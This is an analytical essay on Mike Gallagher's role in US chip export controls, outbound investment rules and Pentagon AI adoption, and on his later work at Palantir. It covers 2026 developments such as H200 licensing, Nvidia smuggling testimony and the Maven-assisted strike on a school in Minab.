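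There is a reasonable case for renting chips to Chinese customers instead of selling them, because a cloud company can monitor what a customer does and cut off its access, whereas an exporter loses control of a chip once it is in China. But this advantage depends on the cloud company actually monitoring its customers, and until November Washington had little way to require a data center in Malaysia to do so.

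### Beijing, open chip designs and the Emirates

Gallagher also opposed discussing the controls with China. In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that Raimondo might agree to a working group on export controls during a trip to Beijing. On August 18 he and three other Republicans, including the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, urged her to refuse. They wrote that the policy "should not be up for negotiation, period" (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Gallagher & Lawmakers Urge Commerce Secretary Raimondo to Abandon Chinese Working Group*, 2023). They argued that Beijing offered such groups as if they were concessions and did not intend to give American inspectors meaningful access to Chinese facilities.

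The last point was too sweeping. Three days later, Commerce removed 27 Chinese organizations from a list of buyers it could not verify, because it had completed its checks on them. Raimondo went to Beijing and set up a channel for exchanging information about enforcement, which she insisted was not a negotiation over policy. The Trump administration went well beyond that in November 2025, when it suspended a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies for a year as part of a trade truce with Beijing.

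In November 2023 Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi, Senator Marco Rubio and 14 other members of the House raised concerns that China would use RISC-V to get around Western dominance of chip design. RISC-V is an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor carries out, and anyone can design a chip around it without paying a company such as Arm for a license. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Safeguarding American Chip Design* (2023) proposed that the United States and its allies collaborate on the technology while "ensuring the PRC is unable to benefit from that work".

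This seems unlikely to work. The standard is public, and the foundation that maintains it moved to Switzerland in 2020. Commerce could stop Americans from contributing, but Chinese engineers would still have everything already published and would gain more influence over later development. Making an AI chip also takes a fast design and an advanced factory, which an instruction set doesn't provide. Commerce replied in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks and had to be careful not to harm American companies.

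In January 2024 Gallagher asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42, an AI firm in Abu Dhabi, over what he described as extensive ties to Chinese military companies and intelligence services. G42 denied wrongdoing, but said the next month that it had sold its Chinese investments. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement that involved the American and Emirati governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. By then G42 was also a founding partner of MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor in TikTok's American business.

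This effort had the most promising target of the three. G42 wanted American chips badly enough to give up Chinese partners for them, so the threat of restrictions gave Washington leverage that it did not have over an open standard. But outsiders cannot easily check whether G42 has really cut those ties.

### American capital

The same reasoning applies to controls on outbound investment. In August 2023, President Biden ordered the Treasury to write rules for American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. In late October, Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi urged Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen to finish the rules quickly, warning that the CCP was using the delay to develop technology "with the help of American capital and know-how" (Adams, 2023, *House Select CCP Committee Leadership Urges the Treasury to Implement Outbound Investment*).

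In February 2024 the Select Committee reported that five American venture capital firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese technology companies, including $1.9 billion in AI companies, and that some of the recipients supported the Chinese military or the surveillance of the Uyghurs. The committee's point was that these investments had generally been legal. But two of the best-known firms, Sequoia and GGV, had already announced that they were splitting off their Chinese businesses.

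Gallagher wanted to go further than Biden. In Boyle (2024), *The China Threat*, a conversation recorded at a venture capital firm's conference, he said he would cut off both active and passive investment, public and private, in more sectors. He thought rules for whole sectors would be easier to apply than the government's many lists of banned companies, which he called "a total shambles". Earlier in the conversation, Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Select Committee, worried that protecting selected technologies would lead every industry to lobby to be called strategic. Auchincloss was convinced of the need to protect cutting-edge semiconductors, but almost nothing else.

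The Treasury's rule took effect in January 2025. It bars Americans from investing in Chinese developers of the largest AI models or of AI for military use and mass surveillance, and requires them to report investments in developers of some smaller models. Congress wrote the program into law in the defense authorization act for 2026, overcoming the House Financial Services Committee's long resistance, and extended it to hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing. The law largely exempts publicly traded shares, so most of the passive investment that Gallagher also wanted to stop remains legal.

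### Whether the controls work

Chip companies raised three main objections, the first of which was lost revenue. Nvidia told Reuters in 2023 that a ban on its AI chips would mean "a permanent loss of opportunities for the US industry". Smaller companies complained that they could not understand the rules and might abandon legal sales to be safe. In January 2024 the Select Committee asked the heads of Intel, Nvidia and Micron to testify about the challenges their industry faced, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Select Committee Seeks Testimony From 3 Chipmakers*. The industry did lose revenue, but demand elsewhere has more than made up for it. In one quarter of 2026, Nvidia's Chinese sales of older chips came to $2.4 billion, or about 4 percent of its total revenue in the same quarter a year earlier.

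A more serious objection is that controls push China to do without American chips. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese chips were taking over their home market by August 2026. The controls probably sped this up, because they gave Chinese buyers a reason to accept worse products from suppliers nobody could cut off. But when Washington relaxed the rules, Beijing itself held back imports, which shows that it had already decided to replace American chips. Selling China more of them would not keep it dependent for long, as Gallagher and his colleagues had argued in their August 2023 letter.

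Both sides cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models startled American investors in January 2025. By its own account, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chips with full computing power but a slower link. Its engineers compensated for the slower link by limiting how far data had to travel between machines and setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication. Critics of the controls concluded that they had only made Chinese engineers more efficient. Supporters pointed out that Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023, and that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said his problem was access to chips, not money.

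On January 28, 2026, after Gallagher had left the Select Committee, its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that documents showed Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help in getting more out of the H800 chip, MeriTalk reported. Moolenaar added that the Chinese military now used DeepSeek's models. He conceded that Nvidia had no public reason to treat DeepSeek as anything but an ordinary customer, but argued that this was the problem, because nobody could reliably tell civilian buyers in China from military ones.

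DeepSeek's success is good evidence against the 2022 rule, because it showed that clever engineers can overcome a slow link between chips. The bureau was right to stop relying on bandwidth. The success is weak evidence against the 2023 rule, because the H800 had as much computing power as the H100, so DeepSeek's engineers had not overcome a shortage of it. Liang's remark also suggests that investment controls matter less than chip controls, since a Chinese hedge fund paid for DeepSeek and it didn't need American venture capital.

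Chinese models have stayed fairly close to the best American ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that they had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. This does not settle the argument either, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without controls, or with controls that Chinese companies could not get around.

### Chip sales and smuggling in 2026

The 2023 thresholds still apply, but the Trump administration has made large exceptions. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses for the H20, then allowed sales again that summer in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200 to vetted Chinese customers, who must certify that they will not use it for military purposes. The government collects a 25 percent tariff by routing the chips through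 the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The H200's computing score is more than three times that of the A800, the chip that prompted Gallagher's letter.

Deliveries of H200s to China were still negligible in July 2026, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. In August Beijing admitted the first ones for ByteDance and Tencent, but most of the chips that each company could buy under its American license had to stay outside the mainland. Meanwhile, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In November Nvidia stopped shipping the licensed chips, according to Betz (2026) in *Nvidia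 halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had stepped down as chief executive over his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips to China.

Nvidia soon reinstated Huang, and on December 3 he testified before the Senate Banking Committee. After years of denials, he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first public acknowledgment of smuggling into China. Huang said Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025 after Megaspeed kept Nvidia from inspecting some of the chips. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen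 Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The industry's third objection is that smuggling lets China get the chips anyway while honest sellers lose money. But smuggling also undercuts the second objection, because Chinese companies would not pay smugglers for American chips if domestic ones were just as good. The controls' effectiveness depends on how many chips get through, and Huang gave the senators no reliable way to determine that number.

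When Gallagher left Congress, he wanted tighter limits on China's access to American technology. In the conversation with Boyle, he called for closing the "loopholes for licensing exemptions" and complained that Huawei was recovering partly because it could still get American technology. The H200 licenses are a far bigger exemption than any he complained about. He now also has a commercial reason to be tactful, because Palantir announced a partnership with Nvidia in October 2025.

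Two bipartisan bills would tighten the rules again. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block chip sales much as it can with arms sales, a power Gallagher did not have when he wrote to Raimondo.

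## Bringing AI into the armed forces, first in Congress and then at Palantir

Gallagher thought the American military had the data and the suppliers it needed to lead in AI but was too slow to use either. On February 9, 2023, at his first hearing as chairman of the cyber and innovation subcommittee, he asked what kept the Pentagon from adopting new technology quickly, "particularly commercial technologies". He was still asking in March 2024, a few weeks before he left Congress. He now works for Palantir, which sells commercial technology to the Pentagon.

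### The complaint about slow buying

The witnesses at that first hearing largely agreed with him, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *The Future of War* (2023). Christian Brose, the chief strategy officer of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, said Congress could do nothing to produce more big ships and aircraft within the next several years, but could buy large numbers of small, cheap, more autonomous systems in that time. He thought the money, technology and legal authorities for this already existed.

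Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral who had been executive director of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, compared two launchers for Harpoon anti-ship missiles. Ukraine improvised one in two months with help from Boeing, the Danish army and the US Navy. Taiwan, whose order Washington approved in 2020, expected its newly designed launchers in 2027 or 2028. Ukraine was at war and accepted something makeshift, which explains part of the difference, but bureaucracy could still account for much of Taiwan's wait.

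At the July 18, 2023 hearing, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI testified that American military equipment generates 22 terabytes of data a day. Most of it goes to waste, he said, on hard drives that people later overwrite or leave in closets. Twenty-two terabytes is not much, since it fits on one large hard drive, but Wang's point was that nobody else has this data. He added that commercial AI models had learned from practically no military data, so they would do poorly on military problems. He wanted the Pentagon to send as much of its data as possible to a central repository and label it for training AI.

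Wang also said the Pentagon had not begun any new "pathfinder" projects, which develop new military uses of AI, since Maven in 2017. Maven started as an effort to have AI analyze imagery. When Gallagher asked why nothing had followed it, Wang talked about the Pentagon's fragmented handling of data and did not really answer.

Wang's third set of figures, in the House Armed Services Committee transcript, compared military spending on AI. He estimated that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, put 1 to 2 percent of its budget into AI, against 0.1 to 0.2 percent for the Pentagon. He also said China was spending three times as much as the United States on military AI. The two claims are consistent, because China's announced defense budget was a little over a quarter of the American one, so ten times the share comes to nearly three times the money. But China does not publish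 what its military spends on AI, so any such figure is an outsider's estimate. Richard McCormick, a Georgia Republican, pointed out that American companies were investing heavily too. Wang agreed, but said this would not by itself give the military an advantage.

Wang's company supplied the Pentagon, so he had a lot to gain from being believed. All five of his recommendations (more investment, better data, more testing, new pathfinder projects and staff training) could have created work for the company. Brose was in a similar position, since Anduril sold the kind of cheap autonomous systems he recommended. The subcommittee needed people who knew the technology, many of whom were selling it. Montgomery's testimony deserves more weight on this point because he worked for a think tank.

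At his last hearing on the subject, on March 22, 2024, Gallagher said the committee had held nine hearings on new technology since that Congress began, yet the Pentagon seemed to have made little progress on its own AI and software directives. In the House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025), he says no adversary appears "as formidable as the change-resistant culture" at the Pentagon.

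Craig Martell, the Pentagon's departing chief digital and AI officer, replied that a central office could not build all of the military's AI. His staff were making the data usable and giving units the tools to build their own software. On one large project to connect the services' command systems, engineers sat beside the troops and changed the software within days. That was a good answer about one project, but Gallagher was complaining about the whole department. Ro Khanna asked a more useful question, which was whether Congress had already done everything it needed to do and only implementation remained.

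### What became law

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024, which Biden signed in December 2023, contained several provisions on subjects the subcommittee covered. The one closest to Wang's testimony gave the chief digital and AI officer authority to access and control data from across the department, and set up a council to govern how that data was used. It did not require the officer to use that authority, so a unit could still keep its data on its own hard drives until a senior official challenged it.

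The act also ordered a bug bounty program to pay outsiders for finding flaws in the large AI models the Pentagon was adopting. It called for a study of the weaknesses of military AI and a prize competition for tools that detect or watermark AI-generated content. It gave the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, a permanent legal basis and a director who reports to the secretary of defense. House and Senate negotiators settled the final text, so Gallagher shares the credit with many others. Most of the AI provisions told the Pentagon to plan, study or organize something, and did little about the incentives of the officials who decide what to buy.

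The proposal for AI cooperation among the Five Eyes took longer. In November 2023, four months after Gallagher raised the idea with Wang, he and Khanna introduced the Five AIs Act. The bill, which did not pass, would have ordered the secretary of defense to set up a working group to coordinate AI among the five countries. Eight months after Gallagher left Congress, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 created a Pentagon working group on AI coordination with allies and partners, which looks like the same idea with a wider membership.

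The Five Eyes had a practical need for such a group. At the July hearing, Elissa Slotkin said they had spent generations learning to share intelligence, but she did not know whether they could share data where they had no joint system. Coordinating data is a much smaller task than agreeing on common rules for AI, and a working group cannot make binding decisions.

### The job at Palantir

When Palantir hired Gallagher in 2024, it said he would "help lead" its defense business, according to Defense Daily's *Palantir Hires Former Rep. Mike Gallagher For Defense Business*. That August, in Nextgov's *Mike Gallagher talks priorities as Palantir's new defense business chief*, he said he wanted to build on two recent contracts, expand the company's work in space and with allies, and partner with start-ups and large traditional contractors.

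Palantir's software addresses much the same problem Wang described. It connects data an organization holds in separate systems and lets people search, analyze and act on it. The Maven Smart System, the company's best-known military product, puts information from many sources on a shared map, uses AI to pick out possible targets and helps officers decide what to do about them. Palantir also makes TITAN, a mobile Army ground station that processes data from sensors to help find targets. Two newer products, Warp Speed and ShipOS, help manage factories and shipyards.

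Before Gallagher arrived, Palantir had already won the two contracts he wanted to build on. The Army chose it to lead TITAN in March 2024. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the Pentagon signed a five-year contract in May to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. Gallagher told Nextgov that he saw a "phenomenal opportunity" to put similar capabilities in all the commands. He compared a military without such software to an army with conventional weapons facing one with tactical nuclear weapons. Nothing in the war in Ukraine, where both sides have used AI, suggests so large an advantage.

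His public arguments at Palantir have mostly been about the Pentagon's budget and habits. He and Leon Panetta, a former Democratic secretary of defense, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that the United States was unlikely to match its enemies' production volume and should rely on its ability to innovate (Gallagher and Panetta, in *The Pentagon Can't Wait to Innovate*). In November 2024 he told Axios that software and AI could automate the Pentagon's processes and free up money for more important military capabilities.

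He gave the fullest version that month at the Hudson Institute's *Big Ideas for America's New National Security Team* (2024), where he appeared with Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. Gallagher's first priority was shipbuilding, followed by long-range missiles and other munitions. To pay for them without a much bigger budget, he would shrink the Pentagon's civilian workforce and sell property such as golf courses and hotels. He would also let the Pentagon keep money left unspent at the end of the year and use it for things it could have within two years, such as long-range weapons and "great commercial software".

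The two-year limit follows from his belief that China may attack Taiwan soon, which he held long before he joined Palantir. It also suits a software company, because software is one of the few military products suppliers can deliver that quickly. But munitions are another, and he put ships first even though shipyards cannot meet the deadline.

Gallagher also complained that the Pentagon violates a legal preference for commercial products "almost every week". Palantir sued the Army under that law in 2016 for planning to develop an intelligence system without properly considering commercial ones, and won. Gallagher's complaint may be right, but the Pentagon would probably buy more from Palantir, his employer, if it obeyed the law more strictly.

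### The revolving door

The federal cooling-off law bars former House members from lobbying anyone in Congress for one year after they leave, so Gallagher could not ask his old colleagues to help Palantir until April 2025. He could still advise the company on how to approach them. The law's restriction on former members does not cover the executive branch, so he could also contact the Pentagon from his first day, even though his subcommittee had overseen the company's largest military customer.

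While still in office, a House member who starts negotiating for a private job must notify the Ethics Committee within three business days and step aside from matters that pose a conflict of interest. The notice normally stays confidential unless the member steps aside. News outlets reported in March 2024 that Gallagher was going to Palantir, and his hearing on the Pentagon's slowness with AI and software took place on the day he announced his resignation. There is no public evidence that he broke the rules, and the hearing awarded no contracts. But voters had no way to tell when the negotiations began or how he handled them.

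A critic of the arms industry writes in Common Dreams' *Palantir's Latest Hire Is a Particularly Egregious Turn of the Revolving Door* that 80 percent of the three- and four-star generals who retired over a five-year period went to work in the arms sector. The critic considers Gallagher's case worse than most because he would help Palantir shape national security policy as a whole. The Tech Transparency Project found that many of Palantir's Washington hires were China hawks, and argued that warnings about Beijing help the company sell software.

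Gallagher answers that he is continuing the mission he had in the Marines and in Congress. His record gives this considerable support. He was calling for faster adoption of commercial technology in February 2023, and his views on Taiwan and the CCP are older. The Common Dreams article itself says his views in Congress were remarkably close to those of his new employer. This makes it less likely that Palantir bought his opinions, though a company can reward a politician for opinions it likes, and other members of Congress may notice.

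As a chairman he used to ask what stopped the Pentagon from adopting commercial technology in general, but now he recommends specific products that his company sells. The Nextgov interview did not cover the guardrails or the Pentagon AI ethical principles he had raised in 2023. At Hudson he said that ethics rules on selling off investments, though well-intentioned, discourage successful people from serving in government, and that moving in and out of government would benefit everybody. He told Nextgov that he hoped to "leverage the network" he had built as a legislator, which is what concerns his critics. He was talking about start-ups and investors, but a former chairman's network also includes the officials he used to oversee.

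### Palantir's Pentagon business in 2026

The Pentagon has since adopted Palantir's software quickly. The 2024 Maven contract was worth up to $480 million over five years, and the fiscal 2027 budget request includes more than $1.5 billion to give more people access to the system (Vincent (2026), *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo*). The Army placed $192 million in production orders for TITAN, with Anduril supplying the hardware (Smith (2026), *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders*). It is impossible to tell how much of this growth is due to Gallagher, because Palantir was already expanding when he arrived and has other allies in the Trump administration.

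On August 4, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a one-page memo with the subject line "Funding Palantir". In it, he directed officials to spend up to $243.9 million on the company's services by the end of March 2027 and to look for more money through 2028. He wrote that Palantir was helping the department understand delays in munitions production. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, noted that the memo gave no legal justification for skipping competition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition*, explained that the law allows this in some cases, such as when a need is urgent or only one company can meet it.

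A Pentagon official told Vincent that such memos were standard practice and not exclusive to one vendor, but declined to name another company that had received one. The memo is not a contract, and officials could still document a proper reason before signing one. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with Gallagher's case for Palantir, because a start-up cannot compete for work that the deputy secretary has already assigned to the company. Gallagher had told Nextgov that Palantir's success would make room for a new generation of suppliers and that the government should make it "easier for companies to compete".

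### Maven and the school in Minab

In the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by November 26.

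Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Everyone who has spoken has an interest in the answer, since officials may prefer to blame the software and the companies to blame the officials who used it. Only the inquiry's records could show which data Maven presented, who checked it and how long they had.

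Outdated intelligence can lead to civilian deaths even when no AI is involved. The US government said American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of faulty targeting data and outdated maps. A defender of Maven could reasonably argue that good software would catch such mistakes more often than tired officers do. But even if Maven doesn't make each strike more likely to go wrong, a military that strikes ten times as many targets in a day will make ten times as many mistakes unless it gets better at checking targets.

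If outdated intelligence was the cause, Minab is also relevant to testimony the subcommittee heard in 2023. Wang told Gallagher that AI is only as good as its data and that the Pentagon neglected its data. He and Mahmoudian also asked for proper testing. Gallagher's campaign for speed has done well since then, but it is much less clear that work on data and testing has kept up. In the Brennan Center for Justice report *The Business of Military AI*, Ayoub (2026) warned shortly after the war began that military AI without oversight and safeguards could endanger civil liberties and lives.

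Congress will soon be in a better position to ask. According to Bardella (2026), in *THE REPORT*, a newsletter sympathetic to Democrats, the party won the House and the Senate in November 2026, and its incoming committee chairs are already sending demands with January deadlines. Palantir seems to be preparing. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new emphasis on protecting civilians.

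Palantir has also hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator from Montana (Garrett, 2026, *Palantir hires a former Democratic senator as it faces scrutiny in new Congress*). Tester used to chair the Senate subcommittee that writes the Pentagon's budget. His two-year ban on lobbying Congress, which applies to all former senators, ends on January 3, 2027, the day the new Congress begins.
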